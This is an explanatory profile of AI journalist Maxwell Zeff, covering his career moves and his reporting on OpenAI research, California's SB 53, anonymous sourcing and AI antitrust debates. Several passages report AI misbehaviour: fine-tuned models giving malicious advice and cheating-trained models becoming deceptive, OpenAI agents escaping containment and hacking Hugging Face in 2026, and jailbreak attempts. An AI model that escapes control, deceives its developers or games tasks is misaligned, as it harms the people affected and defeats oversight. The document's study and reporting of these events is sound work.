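# Maxwell Zeff: career and reporting on artificial intelligence

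## Education, early jobs and moves between newsrooms

Maxwell "Max" Zeff is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that build it. As of 1 October 2026, he described himself on X as a reporter covering AI for The Wall Street Journal. He previously worked for three technology publications, Gizmodo, TechCrunch and WIRED, and AI was all or part of his beat at each.

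The beat centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the coverage is about their money, products and staff. The beat also includes AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or their own behaviour. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system act as its developers or users intend.

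Bylines are the best evidence of who employed Zeff on a given date, but they don't show when a newsroom hired him or what his earlier jobs were. The main source for those details is Talking Biz News, a website where Chris Roush, a former dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, posts notices of who has joined or left which newsroom.

### Before Gizmodo

Zeff graduated from the University of Massachusetts, as Roush reported in *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer* (2024). Roush did not say which of the university's campuses Zeff attended, what he studied or when he graduated.

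The same notice lists Zeff's early jobs as an intern at Bloomberg News and at Connecticut Public Broadcasting, and as a production assistant at MSNBC, the American cable news channel. Production assistants are junior staff who help get programmes on air, and the title doesn't show whether Zeff did any reporting there. Roush gave no dates for the three jobs and may not have listed them in chronological order.

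Only Zeff's job at Bloomberg can be roughly dated. *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter* (Roush, 2025) reprinted a staff memo by Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, Zeff's later employer. Barrett credited Zeff with "some of Bloomberg's first stories about the Silicon Valley Bank crisis". The bank, which held deposits for many technology startups, failed on 10 March 2023 after a run. If Zeff wrote some of the first stories, he was at Bloomberg in or around that week. Barrett named no articles, so the claim that Zeff's stories were among the first rests on his word.

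### Gizmodo and TechCrunch

Zeff's first known job with AI as the assigned beat was at Gizmodo, a technology news site. Barrett described Zeff's subjects there as AI policy and content moderation. AI policy concerns the rules that governments and companies set for AI, and content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform removes, restricts or leaves alone.

The exact start and end dates of Zeff's job at Gizmodo are unclear. In an undated notice, *Gizmodo reporter Zeff is departing*, Roush wrote only that Zeff was leaving for a new opportunity. Roush listed Bloomberg among the jobs that came before Gizmodo, and Zeff was apparently still at Bloomberg in March 2023. By 8 July 2024 Roush was reporting the move to TechCrunch. That leaves at most about sixteen months for Gizmodo. The job was probably shorter, since the same period also has to include the rest of the Bloomberg internship,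 any gap between jobs, and the MSNBC job if it fell in between.

TechCrunch, a news site best known for covering startups, hired Zeff to write about consumer news and AI. Roush reported the hire on 8 July 2024. A little under sixteen months later, on 31 October 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity* that Zeff was leaving, without naming his next employer. These are the dates of the reports, and Zeff's first and last days may have been somewhat earlier or later.

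Zeff's posts on the social network Bluesky cover some of the time between. In February 2025, Zeff (2025) shared an article he wrote with a colleague for TechCrunch about Elon Musk's bid to take over OpenAI. In September he was still announcing news with the words "TechCrunch has learned". Nearly all the posts from that year are about AI, including some about AI safety. By then, the consumer half of his assignment had either shrunk or come to mean consumer AI products, such as chatbots and shopping agents.

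Sources differ slightly on Zeff's job title at TechCrunch. Roush called Zeff a "senior writer" in the 2024 hiring notice but a "senior reporter" in the 2025 departure notice, and TechCrunch's own page on Zeff also used "Senior Reporter". TechCrunch may have changed the title, or the first notice may have been slightly wrong. The available records don't show which. TechCrunch's page is the better authority for the title during most of Zeff's time there, because a newsroom knows its own staff's titles. Neither TechCrunch nor Roush described a promotion, so the change should not be read as one.

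### WIRED

Zeff's move to WIRED, a technology magazine, is the best documented of the series, because he and his new employer gave matching accounts in dated statements before he started. According to Barrett's memo, which Roush published on 13 November 2025, Zeff would join the San Francisco office as a senior writer on Monday 17 November and cover the business of AI. Zeff announced the job on Bluesky, also on 13 November, with the same title and assignment. The memo also identified his new employer, which the TechCrunch departure notice had left out.

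Barrett is a very good source on these points because he was telling colleagues where people would sit and what they would do from Monday, and those colleagues would have noticed a mistake.

He called Zeff "relentless" and "well-sourced", and wrote that "few people have delivered more scoops at such a critical time". This was an employer's praise for a new hire, in a memo meant to welcome Zeff. In the same memo, he said the other new hire, features editor Alana Hope Levinson, had "a bottomless well of ideas".

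Some of the praise is open to a partial check. Zeff labelled at least three of his 2025 posts as scoops:

- an account of the confusion inside Humane, a maker of AI gadgets, during its acquisition, when some employees got job offers from HP and others lost their jobs;
- the departure from Meta, after two months, of an executive who had come over from the data company Scale AI;
- OpenAI's reorganisation of its Model Behavior team, along with a new unit for that team's founding leader.

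Zeff chose the labels himself, but the posts do show that he was getting news out of several companies in the months before WIRED hired him. Showing that few others were getting more would require a count of rival reporters' work, which Barrett didn't offer.

"Well-sourced" means that people with inside knowledge are willing to talk to the reporter, which is even harder for an outsider to check. Some of them will appear in print as anonymous sources, whose identity the reporter knows but the article withholds. Readers can judge those contacts only by what a particular article discloses about who its sources are and how they learned what they told him, not by a compliment in a memo.

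### Biographies that lag behind the job

Someone who looks Zeff up may well find a biography that is wrong or partly wrong. HumanX's *Maxwell Zeff*, a speaker page for a conference scheduled for April 2026, lists "Senior Writer" and "WIRED" at the top, but the text directly below still describes Zeff as "a senior reporter at TechCrunch specializing in AI". Zeff was due to start at WIRED more than four months before the conference was due to open.

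Somebody probably updated the heading and left the old paragraph in place. Speakers' biographies tend to be written once and then copied from event to event, and nobody has the job of correcting them. The page has no date, so a reader can't tell which line is no longer correct.

Bylines and staff notices are both better evidence than an undated biography. A byline ties a name to a publication on a particular day, and nobody rewrites it when the reporter changes jobs. A staff notice is nearly as good, for the reasons that apply to Barrett's memo. Freelancers get bylines too, so a single one doesn't prove a staff job, and a notice issued in advance shows only that a move was planned. But a run of bylines that begins soon after a staff notice leaves very little doubt that the reporter took the job.

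HumanX described Zeff as "previously with Gizmodo, Bloomberg, and MSNBC", which lists a reporting job, an internship and a production job without distinguishing them. Roush's notices describe the Bloomberg position as an internship. That is compatible with what Barrett wrote, because interns at a news agency can publish stories and may be asked to help when a bank collapses within days. No source gives Zeff a staff title at Bloomberg, so "former Bloomberg intern" is the safe description.

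Roush's three notices about Gizmodo and TechCrunch describe the internships, the MSNBC job and the university in the same two sentences, word for word, so they count as one account rather than three. Any error in those sentences would appear in all three notices.

### The move to The Wall Street Journal

Zeff's latest move, from WIRED to The Wall Street Journal, has the weakest evidence. He had a byline in WIRED dated 10 September 2026. The evidence for the move is a copy of his X profile stored on 1 October 2026, which reads "Reporter covering AI @WSJ", the Journal's handle on X. His starting date is unknown.

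A profile of this kind is still better evidence than the HumanX page. Zeff controls the account and the stored copy is dated, so the line is his own description of his job and was there by a known day. But for the Journal there is only Zeff's statement, whereas for WIRED there was also a memo from the employer.

Zeff most likely changed jobs in the three weeks between 10 September and 1 October, but neither date is a firm boundary. Editors sometimes hold an article, so a byline can appear after its author has left. People also announce jobs before they start them, as Zeff did four days before joining WIRED. Zeff's first day at the Journal could therefore have been a little before or after those three weeks.

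One copy of Zeff's Bluesky profile still lists him as a WIRED writer. The newest post in that copy is the WIRED announcement of November 2025, so it probably dates from his time there and doesn't show where he worked the following autumn.

Zeff's formal title at the Journal is also unclear. "Reporter covering AI" describes his assignment and may or may not be his official title. For an article from September or October 2026, the publication it appeared in shows whom he was writing for more reliably than any profile does.

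## Reporting on AI safety at TechCrunch, 2024 to 2025

At TechCrunch, Zeff mainly wrote three kinds of articles on AI safety: accounts of AI companies' research on their own models, news about laws and company policy, and interviews and analysis. Each kind relies on different sources of evidence, so readers have different things to check.

### OpenAI's research on its own models

Zeff covered two OpenAI research findings that are easy to get slightly wrong in a short summary. Readers can learn from his articles what OpenAI reported, but can't use them to confirm that the findings are right. A reporter can't retrain the model or look inside it, and news articles often appear before anyone outside the company has had time to repeat the work.

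OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had previously used written safety rules only to produce training examples, from which the model had to infer the rules. OpenAI instead taught its models the text of the rules. It started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Its researchers gave the model the relevant rules with each question, collected the reasoning and the answer, deleted the rules from the record and trained the model on the rest. This taught the model to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage, a second model with access to the rules scored the answers, and further training favoured reasoning that led to high scores.

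In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how a pornography site can take payments that the police can't trace. The model, o1, decodes the request, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

The deletion of the rules is the step that summaries are most likely to omit. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz explained the method as telling the model its policies and then having it think about whether to comply. That is a fair one-sentence summary, but a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI gives the model the rules with every question. Any news account of the method, including Zeff's, is worth checking for the same ambiguity.

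OpenAI reported that o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, than its own GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that it was less prone to refusing harmless requests. But OpenAI chose the competitors and ran the tests, some of which were internal. The other three were also not reasoning models, so the comparison alone can't show how much of the gain came from learning the rules and how much from having time to reason. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributed unsafe behaviour to the base model, from which training started, and used this to make answers safer when the model generates them.

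The second finding, from June 2025, concerns emergent misalignment. Other researchers had already found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect was much wider. The team, all at OpenAI, trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. One copy, trained on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

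To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training. The most important one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in an ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the badly trained copies reduced them, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them, including the rest of those characters' behaviour.

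OpenAI also published a plain-language summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), where a reporter short on time would probably start. The summary is slightly more optimistic than the paper. It suggests that developers might be able to "fix the problem before it spreads", and reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0%. That hardly differs from the paper's figure of 0.1%, which comes from a single ambiguous answer.

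A more important difference is that only the paper includes a warning that the results don't imply light retraining can cure every kind of misaligned behaviour. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal by the end of the retraining. Models trained to cheat on real coding tasks also became more deceptive, even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues called their case "relatively straightforward" because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

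Research outside OpenAI has since supported the main finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Strengthening single features made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the persona inside models before any bad training, as OpenAI's explanation predicts.

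### Laws and company conduct

News of an announcement is easier to check than research, because the company's statement or the text of the law is usually public. A reporter writing that day can establish what a company or government announced and when, but not whether the company will keep its word or whether the reasons it gave were the real ones.

Zeff's report on SB 53 is an example of this. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Wiener bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while it was still before the legislature, and KQED reported that no other large AI company had yet done so.

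Anthropic said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It liked that the bill relied on disclosure rather than the technical requirements in SB 1047. It also said that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and would keep competitors from gaining an edge by disclosing less. So the endorsement probably required little of Anthropic and may have helped it commercially, though that doesn't make its safety argument insincere. Anthropic also warned that the bill's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests.

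Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

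- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of the models, normally every three months;
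- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not silence or punish them for reporting serious dangers.

Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, including reporting incidents and producing a simpler report on each new model. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

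Under the law, each large company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California still sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

SB 53's reporting rule also turned out to be narrow. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law's wording helps explain this. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases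 catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described his September 2026 order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, the state recommended mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called SB 53 a "critical first step" and said California would need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Anyone using a September 2025 article to find out what California requires should therefore check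 it against the enacted text and any newer laws.

Zeff also reported on what companies chose not to disclose. In April 2025, he posted that OpenAI would not publish a system card, its standard safety report, for its GPT-4.1 model. He gave the company's reason, that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but introduced it with the words "The company's excuse?" Readers can check that the report is missing and that OpenAI gave this reason, but the word "excuse" is Zeff's judgement.

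Under SB 53, whether a model is at the frontier depends on how much computing power went into training it. OpenAI could still say that a model wasn't at the frontier, but outsiders would have trouble checking this because developers often don't disclose the figure.

In August 2025, after another outlet found that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" chats with teenagers, Zeff reported that Meta was changing the chatbots' training in response. His post said that the new training meant the chatbots "can't have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenage users". Taken literally, this is too strong, since training makes a behaviour less likely but rarely rules it out. The post establishes that Meta promised a change, but finding out whether the change worked would have required testing the chatbots afterwards, preferably by someone outside Meta. Zeff also reported that Meta called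 the changes "interim", which helped readers see that the policy might change again.

### Interviews and analysis

When Zeff quotes someone he interviewed, the article is good evidence that the person said it. How reliable the statement is depends on what that person could know.

In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of the full conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user whose case The New York Times had made public. Fortune (2025) reported that Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free.

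"I'm really concerned by how OpenAI handled support here," Adler told Zeff. Adler had the chats to work from and had worked at OpenAI, but he left before the incident, which Zeff dated to May 2025, so he didn't see how staff dealt with it. When he left, he publicly warned that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety measures. That gives readers some reason to expect a critical reading from him, though it doesn't make the reading wrong. Brooks's case shows that a spiral of this kind can happen, but measuring how often would require data from many users, most of which OpenAI holds.

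OpenAI later published a blog post on mental health claiming that its efforts were working, according to an article from Santa Clara University. The same article quotes an earlier warning by Adler that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them. His warning is reasonable and also applies to company research on alignment. But OpenAI can see far more conversations than Adler could, so its figures would be useful if outsiders could check them.

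In other interviews Zeff kept a similar distance from the people he quoted. In May 2025 he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, stood in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Amodei argued that they didn't and that today's models hallucinate less than humans do. Zeff wrote that Amodei "claims" this, which is an apt verb for a statement about AI's prospects from someone whose company sells AI.

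The same month, Zeff reported on a study that accused LM Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, of helping some large companies game its rankings. Researchers at Cohere, which develops AI models itself, had led the study, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. Zeff asked Ion Stoica, a co-founder of LM Arena, for a response and included it in the same short post. Stoica said that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis".

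Zeff does give his own opinions in his posts, mostly about products. He thought that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, needed too much help from its user to count as truly autonomous. He also criticized a version of Meta's Llama 4 that did well in LM Arena's rankings, writing that "no one would ever want an AI chatbot that talks like this".

Zeff was much more reserved about the dangers of AI. In his posts from January to November 2025, he did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was or whether AI development should slow down. When he wrote in March 2025 that weak creativity might keep today's models from reaching superintelligence, he attributed the idea to "some experts". A firmer view might appear in an analysis article, where a reporter has more room to argue, but it would count as Zeff's only if the article has his byline and he isn't reporting someone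 else's opinion.

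## Reporting on OpenAI at WIRED, and how to weigh its sources

In December 2025, less than a month after he was due to start at WIRED, Zeff reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. WIRED's headline was "OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy". The staffer was Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September. *OpenAI has become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms*, a listing on the newsletter site Ben's Bites, credits the article to Zeff.

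Other outlets soon retold the story, often in stronger language than WIRED's. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) is the most useful retelling for checking the evidence, because it usually explains how WIRED knew each detail.

### The evidence in the December 2025 report

| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI became more guarded about publishing findings on AI's economic harms | Four anonymous sources | Disputes it |
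| At least two people left the economic research team, partly out of frustration over this | Anonymous sources, though Cunningham's change of job is public | Its quoted reply doesn't address the departures |
| Cunningham's parting message described a tension between research and advocacy | Anonymous sources' account of the message | Its quoted reply doesn't address the message |
| Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns on Slack | A message that WIRED saw | No known dispute |
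| OpenAI has widened the team's work | A named OpenAI spokesperson | Its own claim |

Kwon's message is the strongest evidence, since WIRED saw the text. Kwon wrote that his view of hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them", but that OpenAI had put AI into the world and had to "take agency for the outcomes". In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore writes that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

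The message shows that a senior executive felt a need to address the issue after Cunningham left, but not that anyone blocked a paper. An executive who wanted fewer gloomy findings could have written it, and so could one who wanted OpenAI to do something about job losses as well as study them.

Cunningham's parting message is also a document, but eWeek attributes its contents to WIRED's sources. They said Cunningham had described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Because the phrase is secondhand, it is safer to credit it to WIRED's account than to quote it as Cunningham's exact words.

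If several of the four sources had read the message, they are good evidence of roughly what it said. They are much weaker evidence that Cunningham was right, because they would only be repeating his judgement. He was well placed to judge. METR's *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page at the AI-testing nonprofit where he now works, confirms that he was an economist on the team and co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. But he was leaving, and people who leave an employer in frustration may see its motives in the worst light.

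### Weighing the four anonymous sources

WIRED described its sources as "close to the situation", which could include current employees, former employees and outside researchers who worked with the team. Landymore mentions one economist, also anonymous, who used to work with OpenAI and told WIRED that the company was increasingly publishing work that flattered its own technology. It isn't clear whether this person was one of the four.

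How much weight to give Zeff's unnamed sources, like the people he quotes by name, depends largely on what each could know. A member of the research team would know if a paper had stalled, but might only be guessing at an executive's reason for stalling it. That person's account is therefore better evidence that OpenAI did not publish the paper than that it did so because the paper was bad for business.

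Four sources are better than one only if they learned what they know separately. Four colleagues who each had trouble publishing would be strong evidence of a pattern, but four who had all heard about the same colleague's trouble would be closer to a single source.

Precise claims are also easier to check. If a source names a paper, its main finding and the week a manager turned it down, OpenAI can respond to the charge and other reporters can look into it. "More guarded" describes a trend, which is hard to prove or refute from outside the company. Neither eWeek nor Landymore names a paper that OpenAI stopped.

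A story with anonymous sources can still be strong. Employees who discuss internal disputes can lose their jobs, and some of the people who know most will talk only if they aren't named. But readers can't compare the sources' accounts as Zeff could, so they rely partly on his judgement and on WIRED's editing.

Some support comes from an on-the-record statement by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the company's output was "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes the passage. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage's team included the economic research group until OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the group under its new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji.

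Brundage's complaint makes the later account more believable. But it was more than a year old by then, and it concerned the amount of review rather than the hiding of bad economic news.

Gizmodo also repeats WIRED's report that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who has a reputation for political damage control. This is some reason to worry about the team's independence, since Lehane's job includes protecting the company's public image. It is not evidence that he interfered with any particular study.

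### OpenAI's reply and its later research

OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, its first chief economist. Friedlander said the team's work helped people understand where benefits were emerging and where "disruptions may arise".

This contradicts the anonymous sources less than it seems to, because a team can take on more subjects and still hold back some of its results. An outsider would need to see the team's unpublished drafts to settle the matter, and only OpenAI has those.

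OpenAI has since published work on job losses. In April 2026, its labour economist released *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which sorts more than 900 occupations by how much of the work AI could do, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep people employed. Richmond used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model to make the second and third judgements. He put 18% of US jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation and wrote that employment might fall in another 24%. About 12% could grow, and 46% would probably change less in the short term. He warned that these figures were not forecasts of job losses.

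The company would hardly have released those figures if it refused to publish anything negative, but they don't disprove the December report. Its sources had described reluctance, not a ban, and the study came out four months after the criticism. The study's presentation was also fairly reassuring. MarketWatch, in a story carried by Morningstar, described it as pushing back at gloomier forecasts and wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk.

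According to the same story, reorganisation or expansion was more likely than outright job losses among those 18%. Richmond had written this about jobs highly exposed to AI, a group about three times as large. The 18% are the jobs in that group that he thought AI was most likely to automate.

OpenAI's economic research team listed layoffs and the distribution of economic power among its subjects in an undated post, *The "How" and "Why"*. OpenAI (2026) also opened a programme in June for outside economists, who can use its tools and data under agreed "review processes". Outside researchers have less reason to protect OpenAI than its own staff do. Their independence will depend on whether the company can delay or stop a paper during review, which it did not specify in the announcement.

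Cunningham does not appear to have publicly confirmed or disputed WIRED's account. His METR page lists the OpenAI job but not his reason for leaving.

The report is good evidence that the team had an internal dispute and that at least one economist left because of it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed particular findings.

### How the story changed in the retelling

In WIRED's account, Cunningham described a tension between two roles. Landymore wrote that, according to Cunningham, the team was "veering away from doing real research" and acting as OpenAI's "propaganda arm". A team under tension may still be doing sound research, but in Landymore's version the other role has mostly displaced it. "Propaganda" is also harsher than "advocacy", because most people take propaganda to be misleading, while an advocate can argue for one side honestly.

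Landymore's headline went further and described the departing researcher as saying that OpenAI was "hiding the truth". None of the accounts attributes those words to Cunningham, though they could fairly describe holding back unwelcome findings.

The clean-energy site CleanTechnica then drew on Landymore's summary for *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), a headline that attributed one critic's argument to several researchers. WIRED's sources said that at least two people had left, but the story includes only Cunningham's parting message. The claim had by then passed from Cunningham to WIRED's sources, Zeff, Landymore and finally CleanTechnica, with the word "propaganda" entering at the fourth step. CleanTechnica also printed WIRED's headline and a line with OpenAI's position, so an attentive reader could notice the difference.

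Other versions differed from the original in smaller ways. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) replaced the advocacy phrase with "informal promotional entity", which sounds like a different accusation. Gizmodo kept the word "advocacy" but left out the tension, writing that the team was "pretty much" functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Gizmodo and Landymore both left out Friedlander's reply, including OpenAI's claim to have expanded the research.

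Like Roush's matching notices, these retellings count as one account because they all depend on WIRED's reporting. Readers can check the original for how WIRED described its sources, which documents it had seen and what OpenAI said in its defence. Other writers cut those details first when they shorten the story.

### The antitrust report of September 2026

In September 2026, Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether organising an industry-wide slowdown in AI development would be legal under antitrust law, which restricts agreements that weaken competition, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. If AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, even for safety reasons, customers could get worse products for the same money.

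By then OpenAI's interest in a slowdown was public. On 28 July, staff at several AI companies had published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

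The signatories wanted the option of pausing later, but the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The letter had more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement by a member of Congress who backed the letter.

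The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. That would give OpenAI an obvious reason to ask Congress what the law allowed.

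This makes Zeff's report plausible but doesn't confirm it. The best evidence would come from someone who took part in the conversations, at OpenAI or in a congressional office. OpenAI might talk because it wants the public to know that it takes safety seriously, and a sceptical lawmaker might talk to expose a request for special treatment. A meeting is easier to confirm than a gradual change in a company's attitude, because it happened on a particular day and more than one party knows about it.

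On 14 September, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) also described OpenAI's approach to Congress, but it may not have drawn on separate information. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later provided stronger support, reporting that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability.

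Asking whether something is legal, however, is different from asking for an exemption. A company that asks the first question might drop the plan if the answer is no. By October the debate was mostly about exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), an opinion article in the Washington Monthly, argued against granting the companies one, and the magazine's summary called their request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Zeff's narrower claim is a better starting point for readers who want to know what OpenAI itself asked for.

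On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs argued that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement and cited the July letter as an earlier step towards it. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

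A complaint gives only one side's allegations, and public support for an idea doesn't prove the companies made a deal. But Amodei had raised the antitrust problem himself, writing that it would help if the government mediated such talks "or at least" enabled them. Lawyers and policy experts were still debating the issue in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety agreements between AI companies needed special protection or whether existing law was enough to distinguish genuine agreements from cartels.
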